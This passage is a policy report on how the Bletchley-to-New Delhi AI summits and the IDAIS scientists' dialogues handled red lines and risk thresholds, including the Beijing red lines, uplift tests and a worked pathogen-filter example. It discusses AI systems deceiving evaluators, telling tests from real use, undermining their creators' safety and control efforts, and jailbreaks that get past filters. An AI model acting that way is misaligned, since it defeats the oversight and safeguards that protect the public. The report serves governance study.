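# How the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi treated red lines drafted by experts

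## The summit series and the scientists' dialogues

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments and the companies that build advanced AI systems discuss the technology's risks and uses. Four have taken place so far, at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Over the same years, scientists and campaigners drew up "red lines" for AI and asked governments to adopt them. A red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may build or do with it, that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. Some people worked on both the summits and the red lines, but the experts' statements had no formal standing at the summits, and governments were free to adopt or ignore them.

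### How the summits work

| Date | Place | Host | Official title | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (by companies) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
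| February 2026 (scheduled for 16–20) | New Delhi | India | India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi declaration |

No treaty established the summit series. Each host country sets the agenda, chooses the guests and supplies its own staff. There is no permanent secretariat, so nobody is responsible for checking at one summit what governments promised at the last. The declaration that governments endorse at the end of each summit has no legal force.

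*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo written for policymakers shortly before the Paris summit, described an "improvised sequence of summits" and counted its lightness as a strength, because governments met often enough to keep up with the technology and could use one summit to set work for the next. In Seoul, for instance, they got companies to promise to present safety frameworks in Paris. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds to those it finds. The memo also credited the first two summits with an international scientific report on AI risks and with several AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

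This account is friendly, and people who had organised earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it. But Velasco and colleagues also saw how much depends on the host. The early hosts knew advanced AI safety well, and later ones might know it less well. A host can also change the agenda. The Bletchley summit dealt with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Seoul hosts added the technology's benefits, and the French organisers added tracks on topics such as culture and the future of work. Velasco and colleagues wanted advanced AI to stay at the core, and their proposed reforms included a small standing team.

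Companies attend these meetings alongside states. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day at Bletchley, lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union in the same sentence as "industry leaders" from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and four others. China attended the summit but does not appear in that sentence. Research institutes and campaign groups also attended. The guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Any red line would bind the companies first, and they were present while governments discussed how to test their models.

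The scientists also had a link to the summits through Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He chairs the international scientific report that came out of Bletchley. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the report's second edition, notes that publication was timed to inform the New Delhi discussions. Bengio also helped write the memo on the summit series and has been a convener of the scientists' own meetings from the start.

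### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place two weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, more than twenty AI researchers and governance experts from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and continental Europe met on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places the meeting at Bletchley Park. Bengio convened it with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and the founding dean of AIR. The group released its statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened.

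Nineteen participants signed the statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which is Russell's research group and was a partner in the event, published their names and the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a capability threshold (a stated level of ability that triggers extra duties). The requirement would extend to open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make developers of frontier models submit to independent audits. They said companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

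In its only paragraph on red lines, the group wrote that crossing one should "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, and that governments should work together to build and maintain the capacity for such a shutdown. Before deployment, and already during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the lines. Russell said in the press release that developers who cannot show this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The statement does not list the red lines, and a list came only five months later.

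### Beijing, March 2024: the five red lines

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, about ten weeks before the Seoul summit. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the local host. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the original conveners. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean influential in policy circles. Concordia AI also mentioned UK government officials, but the organisers' list has none.

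IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. An AI system should not have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability that the first system creates.
2. Power seeking. No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
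3. Assisting weapon development. No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and none should breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. Deception. No system should have the ability to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

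The wording of each limit determines what a regulator would have to look for. The limits on replication, cyberattack and deception concern ability, so a system crosses them as soon as it can do these things, even if it never does. The limit on power seeking concerns conduct, and the limit on weapons concerns how much the system adds to what its human users could do without it. Checking the other limits also depends on the deception limit, because a system that can reliably mislead its testers leaves them no way of knowing whether it has crossed any of the others.

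None of the five red lines has a numerical threshold. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a system had crossed one, because the wording depends on "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". The signatories seem to have known this, since they asked for methods to make the lines measurable before there was any real risk of a system crossing them. They also described the list as non-exhaustive, with more to come at later dialogues.

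Under the enforcement plan, each government first registers AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, so that it knows what its developers are building and can stop the distribution of a dangerous model. National regulators then adopt matching requirements. An international audit checks whether each country's rules meet the common standard, and only countries that pass get access to global markets. The penalty would fall on a country's whole industry, which gives its government a reason to police its own companies. As at Ditchley Park, developers carry the burden of proof, and the signatories mentioned rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to meet it. They did not specify which institution would run the audit or which states would have to join for the loss of market access to deter violations.

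On the second day the group took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which neither names the officials nor reports any commitment from them. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley, gave a speech on AI governance in which Concordia AI found no new official position. Xue Lan argued in several public appearances that month for international "bottom lines" on dangers such as loss of control, and Concordia AI thought Chinese diplomats might be open to the idea.

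The same caution applies to signatories from companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed, though neither had voiced major concern about frontier AI before. Concordia AI pointed out that the statement has no binding requirements, so their companies had agreed to nothing concrete. The statement repeats the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety, yet Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed at Ditchley Park and again in Beijing, asked for 10 or 15 per cent later the same month. The Chinese version also has a milder title, which translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and does not mention red lines.

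### Venice, September 2024

The third dialogue, in Venice in early September 2024, dealt with enforcement. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organised it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. IDAIS lists more than thirty signatories, and the group had widened beyond computer scientists. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed, as did Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic.

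IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called the results of the first two summits "laudable" and asked governments to keep convening them and to fund the AI safety institutes properly. It also said that states "must go further than they do today". It proposed an international regime that would, in the longer term, prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

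The main advance over Beijing is a procedure for telling when a system is getting near a red line. It uses "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability that suggest a model may cross a red line or come close to one. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it must give the national authority a safety case. This is a quantitative argument, common in other safety-critical engineering, that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, and a government could require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks shut a model down if someone runs it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

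The signatories explained that the procedure was so heavy because tests give only a coarse picture of what a model can do. Tests can reveal a danger, but a clean result does not guarantee safety. They presented the scheme as a way to build on and harmonise companies' existing voluntary policies. This was a practical choice, and it meant that public rules would draw partly on what the companies had written.

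The group proposed an international body above the national authorities to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires" that set off a response. Market access would again depend on compliance. Because governments are unlikely to take a rival's word on such matters, the signatories also asked for global funds to develop ways for states to verify each other's claims, from independent audits to mechanisms built into AI chips.

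Ya-Qin Zhang said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when drawing up policies and regulations. The organisers' own report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), includes the remark without naming any law or policy, so it is hard to give it much weight.

### Shanghai and the Global Call, 2025

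At the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, the scientists wrote in a new statement that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they presented several cases. This behaviour is close to what the 2024 red line on deception forbids, although the word "consistently" in that line leaves room for doubt about whether any system had crossed it. The 32 signatories included Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Russell, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, and two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry.

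IDAIS summarises the statement as three requests. Governments should require developers to run rigorous safety evaluations and to monitor their models before and after release. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, rather than adding safety at the end. The word "verifiable" reflects the concern from Venice that a limit is of little use between rival states if outsiders cannot check it. The red lines are now about what AI systems do, whereas three of the five Beijing lines depended on what they could do.

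As in Beijing, the group then met senior Chinese officials and company executives. The timing was good, because the World AI Conference, China's flagship AI event, opened in the same city on 26 July with a speech by Premier Li Qiang, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described the Shanghai text as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the Ditchley Park statement, which is nearly two years older, has a better claim to that description.

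Two months later the demand reached the United Nations, with many more supporters. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the General Assembly in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and CHAI had prepared the call. Its home page lists more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations as supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

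The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, in a form that works in practice and with robust enforcement. They cite a wider set of dangers than the scientists in Beijing did, including engineered pandemics and loss of human control but also disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and violations of human rights. The call does not fix a list of red lines or name a body to enforce them. This probably helped to bring so many people together, since a supporter worried about human rights and one worried about self-replicating systems could sign the same text. It also leaves governments to decide most of what the Beijing and Venice texts had tried to settle. The deadline is new, since none of the four IDAIS statements had set one.

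### London, April 2026

IDAIS has issued one more statement since the New Delhi summit. The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, and the four original conveners signed the statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement's English text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news item on preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks.

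This statement has a narrower subject and a shorter time horizon. The signatories expected that within a year people with very little capacity of their own would have access to some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and that biological misuse would follow. They gave the leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, a particular responsibility for coordination. They did not use the term "red line" but proposed capability thresholds for cyberattack, set jointly by governments and developers. Reaching a threshold would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted the thresholds to rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for public authorities, so that developers would not make the important judgements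 alone.

At Ditchley Park the scientists made the oldest demand in the series, that governments be able to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. What they wrote in London bears on this demand, because they called the release of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, irreversible. They gave this as a reason to test such models before release and to delay releasing them.

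## Red lines, risk thresholds and how to tell whether a summit accepted one

In London in 2026, the scientists asked for capability thresholds, whereas the Beijing group had asked for red lines two years earlier. A government that accepted a red line would be agreeing to forbid something outright, while a threshold would usually let a developer go ahead if its safeguards were good enough.

### What makes a limit a red line

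*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post on OECD.AI by supporters of the Global Call, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI behaviours and uses. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) likewise describes the call as a demand for "categorical prohibitions". A developer cannot excuse a breach of such a prohibition by citing the system's benefits or by arguing that it has made the danger small enough. Any exceptions must be part of the red line itself. The Beijing red line on replication, for instance, applies only where no human has approved the copying.

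A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Older industries have set specific numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If a company's estimate exceeds the threshold, the company adds safety measures and estimates again.

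A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, which is easier to test than the harm that might follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition, a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a need for stronger safeguards. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must therefore strengthen its safeguards, but it has not broken a rule and can carry on once they are in place.

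The companies' Seoul commitments qualify the limit with the phrase "unless adequately mitigated", so whoever judges whether the mitigation is adequate also decides whether the limit applies.

### Behaviour, ability and use

Limits also differ in what they apply to. A ban on use applies to people. A law against mass surveillance with AI, for example, forbids anyone to deploy a system for that purpose, even if the system is capable of it. A limit on behaviour applies to the design, so the system must be built to refuse when its owner tells it to track the neighbours. A limit on ability, such as the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, is stricter and rules out any system that could do the forbidden thing.

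Governments have mostly legislated against particular uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. A regulator can test a model for a banned capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. Waiting for a violation is a serious weakness when the harm could be as large as a pandemic, and it explains why the scientists' red lines put the burden on developers before release.

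### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a model gives a novice real help towards making a dangerous pathogen in tests. The developer adds a filter that blocks 99 in 100 such requests and wants to offer the model as an online service. The kind of limit in force determines whether the developer may do so.

| Kind of limit | What decides the case | Is release allowed? | Effect of 1,000 attempts |
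|---|---|---|---|
| Red line on ability | What the model can do without the filter | No | None |
| Red line on behaviour | Whether the filtered system ever gives the help | No | The failure is almost certain to show |
| Ban on use | Whether a person misuses the model | Yes | More offenders to catch |
| Capability threshold | Whether the required safeguards are in place | Yes, if the filter meets the requirement | None, unless the requirement covers repeated attempts |
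| Risk threshold | The estimated risk that remains with the filter on | Yes, if few people try | The answer may change to no |

The filter doesn't affect whether the system crosses the red line on ability, because it keeps users away from an ability without removing it. It does matter for the red line on behaviour, since it is part of the system, and a perfect filter would satisfy that rule. But under the rule in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a system must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and this one grants 1 in 100. A small test could easily miss the breach. A tester who makes 20 requests has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing all of them blocked.

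Now suppose that people make 1,000 attempts, each with the same independent 1 per cent chance of success. About ten will get through, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 23,000. One person who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from each refusal. The OECD.AI post makes this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. People find them by deliberate search, so an error rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to what an attacker will achieve. A developer can close accounts after repeated refusals, which would make the simple calculation too pessimistic.

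The risk threshold is the only limit in the table whose answer depends directly on the number of attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm each success causes. In an invented example where the harm per attack is fixed, one in every 10,000 answers that get past the filter leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and the regulator's ceiling is 0.0001 such attacks a year.

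- With 50 attempts a year, the expected number of extra attacks is 50 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.00005. This is half the ceiling, and the developer may release the model.
- With 1,000 attempts a year, the figure is 0.001, or ten times the ceiling. The developer would need a filter that blocks at least 999 requests in 1,000.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. They set it at 1 for a service open to the public and lower when only vetted users have access. It can be higher when the developer publishes the model's files, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, even a filter with a 99 per cent success rate.

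Nobody has good values for the second figure in the calculation. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, perhaps enhance it, prepare it, deliver it and avoid detection. Some of these stages depend on materials and laboratory skill that a chatbot cannot supply. Since the attacker has to get through all of them, extensive help with planning may barely raise the chance of a completed attack, or may raise it a lot if planning was the main obstacle. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the biological evidence is too thin to support a numerical limit.

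### The case for prohibitions and the case for thresholds

Supporters of prohibition have a precedent in arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which reflect the view that some risks are so bad that states should forbid them rather than manage them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that several participants in a closed session of 76 experts in December 2025 preferred to extend the existing weapons conventions to AI through court rulings, because a newly negotiated treaty might turn out weaker.

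Prohibitions are also simple. One former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company under commercial pressure finds it harder to argue its way around a flat ban than around a risk estimate that its own staff produced. But other interviewees worried that a red line drawn too early would hold back useful work.

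The comparison with weapons is weakest for limits on ability. Landmines have almost no peaceful use, but the knowledge that helps a novice with a pathogen also helps people who develop vaccines. A red line on ability would take this knowledge away from everyone, while one on behaviour would leave most of it available, provided the system can tell a vaccine researcher from somebody pretending to be one.

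Thresholds have an advantage here because they let a regulator weigh harms against benefits and can change as safeguards improve. Koessler and colleagues argue, among other things, that risk thresholds help companies spend safety money consistently and avoid locking in safety measures too early. A threshold set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an attractive product, that the risk was acceptable all along.

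But Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable, and that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in each. They advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They think regulators have the best claim to set the acceptable level of risk.

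The choice between a prohibition and a threshold therefore depends largely on how far one trusts the estimates. In the pathogen example, the estimate is poor and the possible harm is enormous, so the flexibility of a threshold mostly benefits whoever makes the estimate. The case for a prohibition is strong there, but weaker for harms that are smaller, more frequent and easier to measure.

### "Meaningful uplift" and how to measure it

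A common objection to both kinds of limit is that their wording is imprecise. Many published limits depend on whether a model gives "meaningful" or "substantial" uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains from using it. Jackson and colleagues argue that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but is not precise enough to enforce consistently. Companies have the same difficulty with their own wording. As Anterola and colleagues note, Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

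One answer is to sharpen the wording case by case. The OECD.AI post suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then working through examples until the grey area between them is negligible. It applies this method to the Beijing red line against power seeking, and suggests banning actions that leave the system with a "substantially greater capability" to reach its goals later. But "substantially" is hardly easier to measure than "unduly", the word it replaces. According to the post, the method should work better for self-replication, which involves actions that an observer can identify.

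Another answer is to use numbers. Jackson and colleagues cite SB 53, a California law that defines catastrophic risk by events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures specify how bad an outcome has to be, but not what a tester should look for in a model.

A test-based definition does. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, set out a way for companies and governments to define the limits promised in Seoul. They use "intolerable risk" more broadly than the Seoul texts do, and include severe harm to human rights and to the economy. For biological and similar weapons, their method builds on an uplift study:

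1. Evaluators recruit two groups of people and ask both to plan an attack. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model.
2. Experts grade the plans for accuracy, completeness and, in some studies, the probability of success.
3. The evaluators compare the groups. The risk is intolerable if, at any relevant stage of an attack, the model raises the probability of success or the quality of the plan by at least 25 percentage points.
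4. If the evaluators measure against human experts instead, the limit is halfway from the novice level to the expert level, as long as this is a rise of at least 10 points.

In the pathogen example, suppose novices score 20 out of 100 with the internet alone and 50 with the model, while experts score 80. The model adds 30 points and brings the novices halfway to the experts, so it crosses the limit on either measure. It may still cross the limit with the filter in place. Raman and colleagues advise that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them or remove them by further training.

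They put the limit at halfway to leave a margin of safety, because tests miss things and mitigations fail. A threshold can also work together with a red line. Self-replication can be a red line, they write, but the threshold should come several levels earlier so that developers have time to react. They say they do not "explicitly draw red lines" themselves, and some of their thresholds call for more risk management rather than a halt. But they are as strict about the worst outcomes as any supporter of prohibition, because they see no benefit that could justify an intolerable risk.

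The 25-point figure is a judgement. Raman and colleagues chose it partly to match a warning level that Anthropic already used, so even this independent proposal draws on a company's number. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* calls a more general difficulty the "specification problem". The more exactly one defines a threshold, the less closely it tends to match the danger it was meant to capture.

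In the Berkeley proposal on deception, Raman and colleagues are highly confident that no model should be able to deceive its evaluators "substantially and persistently" about its abilities or safety. They are less confident in their numerical version, under which a model crosses the limit if it can tell a test from real use at least 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. This limit might catch a harmless model and miss a deceptive one that gives wrong answers on purpose.

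A defined test addresses the objection about vagueness, because two honest evaluators can use it to agree on whether a model has crossed the limit. They may still disagree about whether the test measures the right thing.

### Five questions for a summit text

A summit declaration can discuss a danger at length without limiting anything. The five questions below, written for this report, distinguish a commitment from an expression of concern. No summit or campaign has adopted them.

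1. Does the text name the risk? It has to identify a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. A reference to "challenges" is not enough.
2. Does it promise a limit? Governments or companies have to say that they will set one, and a promise to study the risk does not count.
3. Does it state the limit? A reader should be able to tell what is forbidden, or at what level of risk or ability.
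4. Does it oblige anyone to keep the limit? The text has to say who must stay within it. A voluntary undertaking counts as a partial yes, because a stricter test would fail every summit declaration.
5. Does it provide for checking? Someone other than the party under the limit needs a way to find out whether that party has kept it.

A text has accepted a limit in full only if the answer to all five questions is yes. The third question determines whether that limit is a red line or a threshold. If safeguards or benefits can excuse what the text forbids, the limit is a threshold.

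The questions set a standard little higher than the campaigners' own. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview about the Global Call, lists "a clear list of prohibited AI uses and behaviours" first among the pillars of a future treaty. Verification is just as important, and many of the experts at The Future Society's session warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without the technical means for it.

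### Were the Seoul thresholds red lines?

The Seoul summit of May 2024 is a hard case because people used both "red lines" and "risk thresholds" for the same text. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the ministers' statement under the headline that 27 nations and the European Union were "to set red lines on AI risk". But the subheading described thresholds at which a risk would be unacceptable "without safeguards in place", which are not the same as red lines.

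The headline had some basis. Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, said that companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", which sounds like a prohibition. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said it was "vital to get international agreement on the 'red lines'" for dangerous AI development, but she was describing an agreement that governments still had to reach. Supporters of red lines have also blurred the distinction between thresholds and red lines, and the OECD.AI post counts the Seoul statement among existing "multilateral red lines".

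For the ministers' statement, the answer to two of the five questions is clearly yes. It names risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight or that help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and governments promise in it to identify thresholds together. It states no threshold, so there was none for anyone to comply with. The statement supports outside evaluation and compatible safety tests, but an evaluator would have had no agreed limit to test against.

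Even if the governments had kept their promise exactly as they made it, they would not have produced red lines. They promised to identify the point at which a risk would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and they listed "implemented safeguards" among the things an assessment might consider. Under such a limit, the developer in the pathogen example could present its filter as the mitigation and ask to release the model.

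## Bletchley, 2023: severe risks named, no limit set

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, but they did not promise any limits. Ministers did not promise even to identify thresholds until the Seoul summit six months later. The outcome at Bletchley was roughly what the host had planned. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*, the British prime minister said a week before the summit that he wanted a first international statement on the nature of AI risks and a global expert panel, and that he would not "rush to regulate". Britain's five published objectives for the summit did not mention limits either. They covered a shared understanding of the risks, a process for cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research and beneficial uses of AI.

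### What governments declared

The UK government published the agreed text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Governments first discussed AI's benefits and its everyday risks, such as bias and loss of privacy, then turned to frontier AI. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models' most significant capabilities. Deliberate harm would come from misuse, and unintentional harm from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation.

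The phrase "issues of control" is mild and could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off. The stronger phrase "loss of control" was the title of one of the summit's roundtables, and the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists it among the most pressing harms.

Governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. They did not specify what a developer should do if a test finds such a capability.

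Each country kept control of its own rules. The signatories would build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that their approaches might differ. The declaration's closest approach to a threshold is a remark that countries could classify risks, "where appropriate", according to national circumstances and law. An international red line needs the same classification everywhere. Under the declaration, two governments could put the same model in different classes without contradicting what they had signed.

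### How China came to sign

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The original signatories include the United States, China and the hosts of the three later summits.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, announced that Britain had invited China to the summit because it was one of the leading nations in AI, James and Young reported for Reuters. The former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider. She urged him to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak replied that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. A week before the summit, he still could not guarantee that a Chinese representative would come, Reuters' *UK PM Rishi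 Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* reported.

China sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, who shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Two weeks earlier, her department had tightened its restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Wu said that countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. Henshall and Gordon (2023) interviewed Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, and he took Wu's remark as a reference to the chip restrictions.

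Wu also called for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms, the South China Morning Post reported. This is hard to reconcile with the scientists' demand that governments be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system. The declaration does not mention open-source models, so both China and governments that wanted tighter controls could sign it without giving up their positions.

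### The scientists' requests and the declaration

The IDAIS statement from Ditchley Park, which CHAI published, describes much the same dangers as the declaration. The remedies differ a good deal.

| Request in the scientists' statement | Counterpart in the Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|
| An international process for coordinating on advanced AI | Yes: further summits, and cooperation through existing bodies |
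| A global network of safety research and governance institutions | Largely: a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety |
| Developers share risk assessments and safety policies with authorities | Weak: governments encourage transparency, but name no recipient |
| Independent audits of frontier developers | Weak: testing and evaluations, which outsiders need not carry out |
| Registration of models above a capability threshold | None |
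| Monitoring of large data centres and tracking of AI incidents | None |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | None |
| Developers show regulators that a system will not cross a red line | None |
| Red lines whose crossing requires immediate shutdown of all copies | None |

The declaration does not contain the terms "red line", "threshold", "prohibit" or "shut down". Governments took up the requests for cooperation and research but left out everything that would have let a regulator stop a developer.

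The scientists' statement came out only a day before governments endorsed the declaration, too late to have had much influence on it, so the empty rows should not be read as refusals. Delegates did discuss similar ideas at the summit. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the statement at Ditchley Park, chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the roundtable chairs, records that the group on loss of control thought restrictions, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable for some aspects of frontier development. The same group held that current models pose no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. The roundtable on the role of scientists wanted "non-removable off switches" and thought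 the burden of proof on safety should stay with the companies selling AI.

The Chair's Summary lists several of these ideas under the heading of "more ambitious policies":

- Some participants wanted to put the companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course.
- One suggestion was to presume that a model above a certain capability threshold is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The thresholds would work as "gates" before deployment.
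- Another was that AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch.

The proposal for gates is close to what the scientists had asked of developers. The off-switch is more modest than their proposal, since it would protect a power station from the AI system running it but leave other copies of the model untouched. Participants adopted none of these policies and agreed to discuss them again at the summits in South Korea and France. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who chaired another of the roundtables and later signed the Venice statement, attended the leaders' closed session on the second day. Cuéllar (2023) recalled in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that those present discussed how to define the thresholds at which AI systems become dangerous.

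### Company policies before the summit

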